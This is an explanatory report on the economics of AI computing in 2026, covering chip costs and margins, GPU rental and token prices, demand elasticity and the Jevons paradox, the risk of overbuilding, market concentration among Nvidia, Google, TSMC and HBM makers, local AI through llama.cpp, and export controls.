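In July 2026, while the memory shortage was making phones more expensive, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its smaller models, by 80 per cent. AI can get cheaper while the chips that run it get more expensive, because newer chips do more work and newer models need less computation to match older ones. "The price of AI" can mean the price of an accelerator, the rent for an hour of its time, the price of a token from a model of fixed quality, or a user's monthly bill.

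| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's main accelerator | about $30,000 (H100, 2023) | $38,000 to $49,000 (GB300, 2025) |
| An hour's rent of an H100 | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.74 (October 2026) |
| A million output tokens from GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 (early July 2026) | $1.20 (30 July 2026) |
| ChatGPT's standard paid plan, per month | $20 (2023) | $20 (early 2026) |

Epoch AI estimated the accelerator prices, and the token prices come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). The first rental price is from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) and the second is from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two rental prices come from different indexes, so the rise of about 60 per cent is approximate.

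### What an accelerator costs to make

Nvidia charges about five times what its B200 chip costs to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the likely production cost at $6,400, within a range of $5,700 to $7,300.

| Part of a B200 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 192 gigabytes of HBM | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Two processor dies | $900 |
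| Packages that fail testing, power parts, circuit board and assembly | $1,500 |

The processor is cheap to make. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60 per cent of the dies work. With 63 dies on a wafer, each working die costs about $450. The memory costs three times as much as the package's two dies together, and it is lost too if the package fails its test.

Jensen Huang said in 2024 that a B200 would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, the margin over production cost is 82 per cent. Nvidia's actual margin is lower, because the production cost excludes research and software, and because Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, which probably have lower margins. The H100 also had a high margin over its production cost, which the investment firm Raymond James estimated at $3,320, according to TechRadar.

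With margins this large, the price of the parts has little effect on the price of the chip. If HBM doubled in price, a B200 would cost about $10,000 to make, and Nvidia could keep charging $35,000 and still have a margin of 71 per cent. Makers of cheap phones have margins too small to absorb a similar increase.

Mass production would also do little to lower the cost of each chip, since most of that cost is the memory, wafers and packaging that every additional chip needs. A big fall in price would have to come from a lower profit margin. At a 50 per cent margin, Nvidia's B200 would sell for $12,800. How long Nvidia can avoid such a price cut depends on its competitors. Google and Amazon already pay only about $4,000 per chip for some of the chips they design themselves, according to Epoch AI.

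Even so, computing has become cheaper. Epoch AI divided the rated performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Nearly all of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the peak performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. These figures use peak speeds, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of running agents.

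### Why old chips became dearer to rent

The rent on a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 companies that rent computing power to one another. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. By March 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and some customers were offering Amazon $14 an hour for a B200.

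Agents, image generators and video generators had increased demand. The memory shortage had also reduced supply indirectly, because server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of memory, which led some data-centre companies to delay or drop projects. AI developers also renewed the contracts on their old H100s, which kept those chips off the market.

Rental prices for newer chips have risen even faster. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, reported that the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in April. By 28 November it reached $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). AIMultiple found a lower median posted price of $7.99 that month, so the exact figure depends on the source.

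A chip rented at $9.52 for every hour of the year would bring in $83,000. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, including the servers, network and building, at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of 48,000 GB300s per 100 megawatts, the up-front cost is about $79,000 per accelerator, so the owner would recover the whole investment in about a year. Few owners do this well, because AI developers rent most of the large clusters for four or five years at lower rates. Still, buyers accept Nvidia's margin because they are paying according to what the chip can earn, as Marshall's rule predicts.

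### Tokens and monthly bills

OpenAI cut Luna's price three weeks after launching it, and credits more efficient software. Rewriting the small programs that do the chip's arithmetic helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent, and further experiments made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. Together these would reduce the cost by about 30 per cent, so the rest of the price cut must have come from other savings or a thinner margin. Competition was probably a major reason for the cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models, and Woolf points out that at its old price Luna would have been a worse deal than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

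Prices for top models, by contrast, have risen. Tunguz notes that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. In August 2026, a token from Fable 5 cost about 42 times as much as one from Luna.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reconciles the two trends using data from the routing service OpenRouter. In that data, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid during 2025 stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because they kept moving to better models.

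Similarly, the standard subscription price stayed at $20 while the models improved enormously. Whether $20 covers the cost of a subscriber depends on how they use the models. The number of people per chip in the next table comes from the three levels of use estimated earlier, which already allow for peak hours and training. The cost column spreads the $79,000 over five years and adds running costs.

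| | People per chip | Monthly cost per person | At November's B200 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light chat | 20,000 | $0.07 | $0.35 |
| Daily assistant | 310 | $5 | $22 |
| Always-running agent | 1.7 | $870 | $4,100 |

If the operator kept the agent's cache between steps, the agent would cost perhaps a third as much, but that is still far more than an ordinary household could afford. A daily assistant would use about a quarter of a $20 subscription at cost, and slightly more than the full $20 at November's rents. In Sub-Saharan Africa, where a $39 phone came to 26 per cent of monthly GDP per person, the assistant would take about 3 per cent at cost and 15 per cent at those rents. Ending the shortage would therefore do more for universal access than most improvements in the models.

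### When cheaper AI needs more chips

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheap steam power found many new uses. Economists call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency the rebound effect. If the rebound is large enough to increase total use, they call it the Jevons paradox. Many people in the AI industry expect the same for chips.

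Whether it happens depends on the price elasticity of demand for tokens. If the elasticity stays constant at −e, then:

growth in tokens = (old price ÷ new price)^e

Suppose better software lets each chip produce ten times as many tokens, and the price falls tenfold as a result.

| Elasticity | Tokens | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 5 times as many | half as many |
| −1 | 10 times as many | the same number |
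| −1.3 | 20 times as many | twice as many |

Whether the industry doubles or halves depends on a small difference in the price elasticity of demand. The threshold is −1, where customers spend the same total amount after a price change as before.

The table assumes that the whole price cut comes from efficiency. If a company instead cuts its price tenfold by accepting a lower margin, each token needs as much computing as before, so even an elasticity of −0.7 means five times as many chips. A price cut therefore raises chip demand more when it comes from lower margins than when it comes from efficiency. The table also assumes that people keep using a model of the same quality. In 2025 they didn't, so the computing needed for each token fell much less than the 1,000-fold figure suggests.

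### How sensitive are customers to price?

Demirer and colleagues made the most careful estimate. Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices, so the researchers could compare how many tokens each company sold per day, using 32,539 observations. A simple comparison gave a price elasticity of −0.55, but this was misleading because good models are both expensive and popular. Comparing only sellers of the same model gave −1.08. The preferred estimate, which also accounted for lasting differences between sellers and changes in demand for each model over time, was −1.11.

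The margin of error around that last figure runs from about −0.7 to −1.5, on both sides of the dividing line. More importantly, the figure measures how customers choose between sellers. A customer who leaves one company for a cheaper rival adds nothing to total demand, so the elasticity for the whole market must be closer to zero. Some of the switching wasn't the customers' decision, since OpenRouter's software can send requests to cheaper sellers. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, but they leave open whether it could occur over several years, as companies find uses for AI.

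From late July to mid-August 2026, OpenRouter added a half-price offer to OpenAI's price cuts, bringing the total discount to 90 per cent for Luna and 60 per cent for a larger model, Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and of Terra 5.6-fold. Taken at face value, these figures imply price elasticities of about −1.1 and −1.9. But roughly three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies' models. Luna and Terra had also launched on 9 July, so their use was growing anyway. When OpenRouter's offer ended and their prices went back up, daily use was 38 per cent higher than during the offer.

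In the newest figures, paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, while the average price per token fell by 83 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). OpenRouter's measure of elasticity dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39 per cent but spending did not rise.

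If use rises by 39 per cent while spending stays the same, the elasticity is about one. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, treats this pattern as a sign that the Jevons paradox is failing, and writes that the elasticity is falling "ever closer to zero". At zero, however, spending would have fallen as fast as prices. He is right that flat spending is a warning to anyone whose plans depend on growth.

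OpenRouter's measure is a poor estimate of elasticity because it counts all the growth from new customers, better models and the spread of agents as a response to price. In 2025, token use rose sharply while the average price hardly changed. OpenRouter is also a small part of the market, and developers use it because it makes switching easy. Overall, the evidence suggests that demand responds less than proportionally to price over a few weeks and perhaps more than proportionally over a few years, though nobody has measured the long-run response well.

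### Necessity and growth

People buy about the same amount of a necessity whether its price rises or falls. If everyone depended on AI in this way, chipmakers would profit during a shortage, but each gain in efficiency would shrink their sales. Explosive growth requires customers who buy much more when prices fall, so the same use of AI can't be a necessity in this sense and drive explosive growth at the same time.

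*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks customers by how strongly they respond to price. Independent developers respond most, followed by chatbot users and then companies that have built AI into their software. Systems that need AI continuously, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, hardly respond at all. The paper argues that supply disruptions will move prices more as the last two groups grow, which is what happens with electricity. Suppose a tenth of the world's AI capacity fails. If the price elasticity of demand is −1.3, prices must rise 8 per cent to bring demand down to match, but if it is −0.2, they must rise almost 70 per cent.

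New uses of AI can keep total demand growing after demand from the old ones levels off. Someone who relies on AI to draft emails won't write ten times as many when tokens get cheaper, but a company might start having agents check every invoice. Demirer and colleagues found signs that some uses are already leveling off. People who wanted translations were content with fairly weak models and paid 17 cents per million input tokens, while programmers used models close to the best available. Chip demand will keep rising only as long as new uses like programming add more demand than efficiency gains remove from the old ones.

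### How phones became affordable, and how AI could

Smartphones got cheaper partly through scale. Scale lowers the cost of AI even more, because a chip can process many users' requests together in a batch. But a company with enough requests to fill its chips already gets most of that saving, so growing from one billion users to five would lower its cost per request only a little further.

Cheap phones also use older processors. The nearest equivalent for AI is a small or older model, and Luna's new price shows how cheap those can be. Older chips are less useful for cutting prices, because a more expensive chip can produce cheaper tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares the older B200 with racks of GB300s on real coding sessions. When each user gets 72 tokens a second, a million tokens cost 6 cents on the B200 and 1 cent on the GB300. At 109 tokens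 a second, the B200 is cheaper, at 8 cents compared with 10. Using older chips to serve poorer customers can therefore save or waste money, depending on the service.

Many people paid for their smartphones in instalments. AI users have no such device to pay off, and a monthly subscription spreads the cost of the data centre, so AI is easier to start using than a smartphone was. But subscribers have to keep paying for as long as they use AI, whereas a phone keeps working after its owner has paid it off.

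Advertising is the most promising way to reach people who can't pay. It funds most of what people do on their phones, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in early 2026. Meta earned roughly $50 per daily user in 2024, or about $4 a month, nearly all of it from advertising. A tenth of that would cover light chat even at November's rents, and the full $4 would nearly pay for a daily assistant at cost. However, advertisers pay far less to reach people in poor countries, so advertising could fund a chatbot for everyone long before it could fund a universal assistant.

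The history of phone prices is only a partial guide. PCs and smartphones became much more capable while their prices fell modestly, but AI models have had both sharp price declines and sharp gains in capability, according to a later version of Demirer and colleagues' study quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. An AI company can give every subscriber a better model in a day, without having to sell each of them a new device, as a phone maker did.

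### The case for a glut

Companies must decide how many data centres to build years before they know how much people will use them. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations generate in cash. In the United States, investment in AI data centres and equipment doubled to 1.4 per cent of GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

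Four of the five companies planned about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. Spread over five years, that is $148 billion a year, or about $10 a month for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and the spending planned for 2027 will add to that. ChatGPT's 100 million subscribers would bring in about $24 billion a year at $20 a month each. Some of the equipment is for ordinary cloud services, but consumers still can't pay for most of the spending. Businesses will have to, and they must keep increasing what they spend.

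If they don't, it will still make sense for companies to run the accelerators they have already bought, as long as the rent covers the running costs. An H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling, which costs 12 cents an hour with electricity at 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Rents could fall by more than 90 per cent from October's $2.74 an hour before owners started switching chips off. Computing time can't be stored until prices recover, and neither can tokens, as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) notes, so owners would have to accept the market rate. Orders for new chips would collapse, because growth accounts for most of them.

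So far the market has been short of chips. The best evidence is the rents, since customers wouldn't pay 60 per cent more for a four-year-old design if they had good alternatives. SemiAnalysis reports that some H100 contracts have been renewed at the same rate as two or three years ago. These renewals also weaken the argument that companies exaggerate their profits by assuming their chips will last six years. Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calling the demand his company already has for 2028 "striking", but this is weaker evidence than the rents because Amazon is selling that capacity.

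The buyers are growing quickly too. Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, to more than $25 billion by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, a figure that has been growing fourfold a year. Investors provide part of this money, though, and they could stop doing so in less time than it takes to build a data centre.

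Some of the shortage may also come from customers' fear of running short. Those who had on-demand chips in March refused to give them up, and data-centre companies rushed to buy equipment before prices rose further. SemiAnalysis, which helps arrange rentals and sells data on them, described this as self-reinforcing and correctly predicted that rents would keep rising. Hoarding would also make any fall in rents steeper, because the hoarded capacity would return to the market once people stopped worrying about a shortage.

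### What happened to memory

Memory makers have been through this repeatedly. In 2017 and 2018 cloud companies bought so much DRAM that prices soared and the makers expanded. Then the cloud companies abruptly cut their orders and used up their stockpiles. DRAM revenue fell by 37.5 per cent in 2019, according to Gartner, even though people needed more memory than ever. After another boom during the pandemic, revenue fell by 38.5 per cent in 2023.

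Memory was always a necessity, and that made its price falls worse. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, a producer that wants to sell 20 per cent more has to cut the price by 31 per cent, and its revenue drops by 17 per cent. If AI becomes a necessity too, makers of AI chips will also risk losing revenue when they cut prices to sell more.

AI computing has several of the conditions that caused those busts: long construction times, a handful of very large customers and buyers who stock up out of fear. But in an AI bust, the first losses would fall on the companies that own or have leased the data centres, and on their lenders, rather than on Nvidia. Memory makers own their factories and keep them running at a loss, whereas Nvidia owns none and could cut its prices by more than half and still make a profit on each chip.

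A general glut before the end of 2027 seems unlikely, because memory will still be scarce. The risk is greater from 2028, when the new memory factories start to open and many of the data centres that companies have now committed to build are finished. If AI companies cut their orders then, the memory makers would have to find other customers, most obviously the phone makers they have been turning away.

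## Who would control chips that everyone depends on?

Nvidia can charge about five times what an accelerator costs to make because most buyers have no good alternative. If people came to depend on AI as they do on phones, that pricing power would affect all of them, even those who never bought a chip. But Nvidia depends on suppliers that also have strong market positions. TSMC manufactures its processors, three companies make nearly all the HBM, and only ASML sells the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Five companies own most of the finished accelerators.

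### How concentrated the industry is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000, a market split equally between two companies scores 5,000, and one split equally among ten scores 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

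The next table shows the index for accelerator sales, measured in H100-equivalents. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI, and the 2025 figures come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same measure and probably the same database.

| Designer | Third quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 832,000 (61%) | 2,960,000 (66%) |
| Google | 183,000 (13%) | 976,000 (22%) |
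| AMD | 169,000 (12%) | 226,000 (5%) |
| Amazon | 132,000 (10%) | 221,000 (5%) |
| Huawei | 45,000 (3%) | 132,000 (3%) |
| HHI | 4,200 | 4,800 |
| HHI without Google and Amazon | 6,600 | 8,000 |

Concentration rose even though Google grew quickly, because Nvidia also gained share and AMD and Amazon fell behind. Epoch AI is least confident about its figures for Amazon, but doubling Amazon's latest figure would lower the concentration index only to about 4,450.

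The last row leaves out Google and Amazon because they made these chips mainly for their own data centres. Before 2026, Google was the only company that bought TPUs directly, though its cloud customers could rent them. A bank or small cloud company that wanted to own accelerators at the end of 2025 was therefore buying in a market where Nvidia had 89 per cent of sales.

The other parts of the industry vary widely.

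| | Largest company | Its share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
| Manufacturing chips for other companies, third quarter of 2026 | TSMC | 75% | 5,700 |
| HBM, 2025 | SK Hynix | more than half | at least 3,750 |
| Ownership of accelerators, end of 2025 | Google | about a quarter | about 1,300 |
| Phone processors, 2025 | MediaTek | about a third | about 2,300 |
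| PC processors, 2025 | Intel | about two thirds | about 5,000 |

TSMC took 75 per cent of pure-play foundry revenue in the third quarter, up from 72 per cent a year earlier, according to Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). Samsung came second with 6.4 per cent and China's SMIC third with about 5. These shares include old and simple chips, so they understate TSMC's position in AI, where it makes nearly all the advanced chips. Samsung has a competing process but still produces too many faulty chips with it to win many orders.

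Ownership of accelerators is the least concentrated part of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An article on longform.social cites Epoch AI's estimates of almost 3.5 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. If the world total was about 21 million, the five companies' 71 per cent share leaves between 5 and 6 million for Google.

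The companies behind the best-known chatbots mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, and that they owned very little of this hardware. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, some of which also sell competing AI models. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it directly.

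### Why it is hard to leave Nvidia

Programmers have used Nvidia's CUDA system to write software for its chips since 2007, and much of that software must be adapted or rewritten to run on other chips. Suppose the rewriting costs $50 million and a competitor's chips are 30 per cent cheaper. A company that spends $1 billion a year on chips would save $300 million in the first year and should switch. A company that spends $10 million a year would need almost 17 years to recover the cost. CUDA therefore deters small customers from switching more than it deters large ones, though coding agents may now be making the rewriting cheaper.

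Software has also helped Nvidia in newer markets. *Nvidia dominates AI robot chips with 69% market share* (Liao, 2026) identifies software as the main reason for Nvidia's lead in chips for AI robots, where Intel has 11 per cent of the market and Qualcomm 5 per cent.

Design costs favour large companies too. If an accelerator costs $1 billion to design, that adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 100,000, but only about $310 if it makes 3.2 million, Google's recent annualised rate. Meta and Microsoft also design accelerators, but Epoch AI reports that they make far fewer than Google and Amazon. Oracle doesn't design its own and planned to install 50,000 of AMD's MI450 chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

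Even a company with a good design needs wafers, HBM and packaging, and established customers have reserved much of the supply. Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, has similar long-term agreements with its own customers. On an earnings call in June, its chief executive, Hock Tan, described commitments to supply Anthropic with another five gigawatts of TPUs from 2027, OpenAI with 1.3 gigawatts of its own chips in 2027, and Meta with three gigawatts by the end of 2028 (MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*). Few newcomers could raise money on the scale of Broadcom's deals before selling a chip. Its partners, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, are helping to finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the first payment was $35 billion (CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

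These contracts make it harder for small companies to enter the market, but they also fund alternatives to Nvidia. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue from 2024 to 2026. Those customers can best afford to design their own chips, and most are doing so.

### How much Google has changed the market

Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Google had already shipped almost 1 million in the last quarter of 2025, so nearly all the growth since then came in one quarter. If total quarterly sales of AI chips grew at their usual rate of 2.5-fold a year, they also doubled over those nine months, to about 9 million. Google's share would then be 22 per cent, the same as at the end of 2025.

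Google's share may have been higher, because Nvidia was moving to its new Rubin chips at the time. If the whole industry sold only 7 million H100-equivalents, Google had 29 per cent. A few quarters of Rubin sales figures will make it easier to tell whether Google is gaining on Nvidia.

Google's decision to sell TPUs to other companies may matter more than the doubling. Google began selling them in July 2026 but still keeps most for itself, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them, and Anthropic disclosed that about $400 billion of its computing commitments involve them. If Google had sold a quarter of its chips to outsiders at the end of 2025, the index for outside sales would have been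 about 7,000 instead of 8,000.

SemiAnalysis argues that customers get some of the benefit of TPUs "even before turning one on", because a company that can credibly threaten to switch can ask Nvidia for a better price. This helps large customers first. A small company benefits only if Nvidia lowers its prices for everyone or cloud companies pass on their savings.

Google reportedly plans to make as many as 15 million AI chips by 2028, a number comparable to Nvidia's projected shipments (TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026)). But even if Nvidia's share fell to half and Google's rose to a third, the market concentration index would still be about 3,700, and both companies would still depend on TSMC and the same three makers of HBM. Google also already owns more AI computing power than anyone else and has a chatbot with a billion users, so if OpenAI used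 Google's chips to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, it would depend more on a direct competitor.

### The pattern in smartphones

Phone buyers can choose from dozens of brands. Apple and Samsung each sold about a fifth of all smartphones in 2025, and the concentration index for brands was only about 1,100 to 1,200. But nearly all phones run Android or Apple's iOS, and most of their processors come from MediaTek, Qualcomm or Apple. TSMC manufactures most of the advanced processors. Apple has usually earned well over half of the industry's profit.

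Control of the software was especially valuable. Google gave Android to phone makers for free, but those that wanted its app store also had to install its search app and browser. In 2018, when most of the world's smartphones ran Android, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over this requirement and related restrictions. A court later reduced the fine slightly.

AI could develop in the same way, with thousands of apps and assistants depending on a few chip designers and data-centre owners. The accelerator market is already more concentrated than the phone processor market ever became. A phone maker that disliked Qualcomm's prices could often turn to MediaTek. Most accelerator buyers have had only AMD as an alternative to Nvidia, and AMD's share has been shrinking.

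### Who would gain from each way of providing AI

If every device had its own AI chip and ran most AI tasks on it, Apple and Google would gain the most power. They control the phone operating systems, so they can decide which models come with the phone and how easily other companies' apps can use the NPU. MediaTek and Qualcomm would also gain, while Nvidia would have much less influence outside PCs and robots. Users would be better protected against losing access, because nobody can ration or raise the price of a chip that a user already owns. The device market isn't currently heading that way. Phone sales have fallen, and shipments of PC graphics chips were 5 per cent lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Peddie, 2026, *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*).

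If people share data-centre chips, the balance of power depends on how much computing they need. The next table shows what it would cost a new company to serve 5% of the world's population, based on the earlier estimates of people per chip and an up-front cost of $79,000 per accelerator.

| | Accelerators | Up-front cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light chat | 20,000 | $1.6 billion |
| Daily assistant | 1.3 million | $100 billion |

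Many companies and most large countries' governments could raise $1.6 billion, and Broadcom ships enough TPUs in about six weeks to provide light chat for the whole world. So if chatbots became a necessity, a chip shortage would not prevent competition between them, though people's habits and stored conversations might. Only a few companies can spend $100 billion, so the more people depend on agents, the more power the owners of the largest data centres will have.

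Giving each person a dedicated chip would make people depend on chipmakers more than either of the other arrangements would, even though it sounds the most independent. TSMC would need decades to make the chips, so someone would have to decide who got one first. Most homes couldn't provide enough power and cooling, so most of the chips would have to sit in data centres, whose operators could switch them off. Owning a dedicated chip would at least protect people from sudden rises in chip rental prices like those of 2026.

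### Does local AI spread power more widely?

Supporters of local AI often argue that it would free people from large technology companies. The best evidence on this is *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), a study of llama.cpp, a free program that runs AI models on people's own computers. Popular apps such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's LLaMA model on an ordinary processor. By March 2026 it supported 104 families of models and 17 kinds of hardware or hardware interface.

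Lee and colleagues examined all 7,681 changes that the project accepted in those three years. They sorted the changes by the part of the program each affected, identified the contributors' employers where possible, and compared the results with the companies' public statements. Individual contributors made about 65 per cent of the changes in the earliest months but only about 30 per cent by 2026, as companies and the project's core team took over.

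Nvidia benefits from a lot of other people's work. The code for its CUDA system received roughly 800 changes, nearly twice as many as the code for Apple's chips, yet Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of it. The most active contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads mostly added thin layers of code that let their chips use what others had written for CUDA. This saved them a lot of work but made them dependent on a system that Nvidia controls.

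Nvidia has also become the main contributor to the project's code for Vulkan, a graphics standard that works on many companies' chips. Its share of changes to that code rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. One of Nvidia's changes added a feature that works only on its own chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all chips could follow. Lee and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to steer a neutral standard towards Nvidia's hardware. It may have had that effect, but a feature for Nvidia's chips doesn't slow down other companies' chips, and the number of changes is a weak measure of control.

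The other centre of influence is Hugging Face, a company that hosts most openly available models. In February 2026 it hired Gerganov and the core team. Its engineers had already helped to build the tools that convert models into llama.cpp's format and download them from Hugging Face's site. The companies that release the models do little of this work. They made 6.7 per cent of the changes overall, and for a typical family of models they made none. Hugging Face therefore has a lot of influence over which models are easy to find and run.

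Still, the study's download figures suggest that local AI spreads power among hardware companies. Among the versions of llama.cpp built for a particular company's chips, Nvidia's CUDA accounts for about 49 per cent of downloads, Apple for 17, Huawei for 13, AMD for 11 and Intel for 9. Those shares give a concentration index of about 3,000, compared with 4,800 for data-centre accelerators. The comparison is rough because the downloads mostly reflect what enthusiasts and programmers use, and many ordinary users get the program inside another app.

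The new intermediaries also have less power over users than a data-centre company has. Hugging Face can make one model easier to find than another, but it can't withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. Anyone may copy and change llama.cpp under its licence, so if Hugging Face mistreated its users, other programmers could continue the project without it. They would need money, though, and llama.cpp's founders joined Hugging Face partly because they had no secure way to pay for the program's upkeep. Local AI gives people protection against losing access, but they still depend on a few companies for new models, new chips and working software.

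### Could China split the market?

The United States can restrict China's supply of AI chips because the industry is concentrated. If dozens of companies in different countries made advanced accelerators, China could buy them elsewhere. Nvidia responded to the restrictions by designing weaker chips for China, but the US government banned those too, according to Epoch AI. It banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023, and the H20, which has about 15 per cent of an H100's computing power, in April 2025. While they were legal, these chips made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip sales.

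The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 per cent, including chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Per person, the United States has received about 30 times more than China, although American data centres also serve users abroad. The other countries, with more than three quarters of the world's population, share the remaining 18 per cent, so most countries will have to import AI if it becomes a necessity.

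The restrictions also guarantee customers for Chinese suppliers. SMIC had a record quarter in late 2026, helped by local demand and orders moving from overseas. Huawei's sales almost tripled between the two quarters in the first table, but its share didn't rise because the market grew slightly faster. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American one. So far, the restrictions have done more to limit China's supply than to create a strong rival to Nvidia.

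If Huawei caught up, other countries could choose between American and Chinese chips and use that choice to negotiate. They might also face pressure to choose only one, and programmers would have to support two sets of hardware and software. OpenAI's policy proposal *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) warns that authoritarian countries' AI exports could make their customers dependent on them. American exports could also create dependence, and a dependent country would be at risk whenever Washington changed its rules.

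### What governments could do

OpenAI's proposal says that "access to AI should be a right". It asks the US government to guarantee loans so that AI companies can buy American-made chips, and to give data centres priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers. But it doesn't propose requiring OpenAI to serve anyone. If governments wanted to make access a right, they could use competition law, require companies to serve everyone, or provide computing themselves.

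Competition law works best before a company gains control. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose technology is in almost every phone processor. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia gave it up two months later. Without that lawsuit, the leading designer of accelerators might also control Arm. Authorities can also act against contracts that punish customers for buying from a competitor.

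But competition law is slow, and it doesn't prohibit a company from winning most of a market by making better chips. The FTC sued Qualcomm in 2017 over how it sold and licensed its phone chips, won in 2019 and lost on appeal in 2020. Even if Nvidia were split into two equal companies, the index for accelerators would fall only from 4,800 to about 2,700, which is well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market, and both companies would still need TSMC. A court victory also wouldn't increase the supply of HBM during a shortage.

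Lee and colleagues propose that the FTC investigate how much local AI depends on Hugging Face and on features that work only on one company's chips. The investigation would be cheap and useful. They also want a rule requiring large open models to come with tested software for at least one kind of chip besides Nvidia's. This would reduce volunteers' work, but it would apply only to companies that release their models openly, and some might stop doing so. The FTC would also have trouble enforcing the rule against Chinese companies, which designed more of the models in llama.cpp than any other group.

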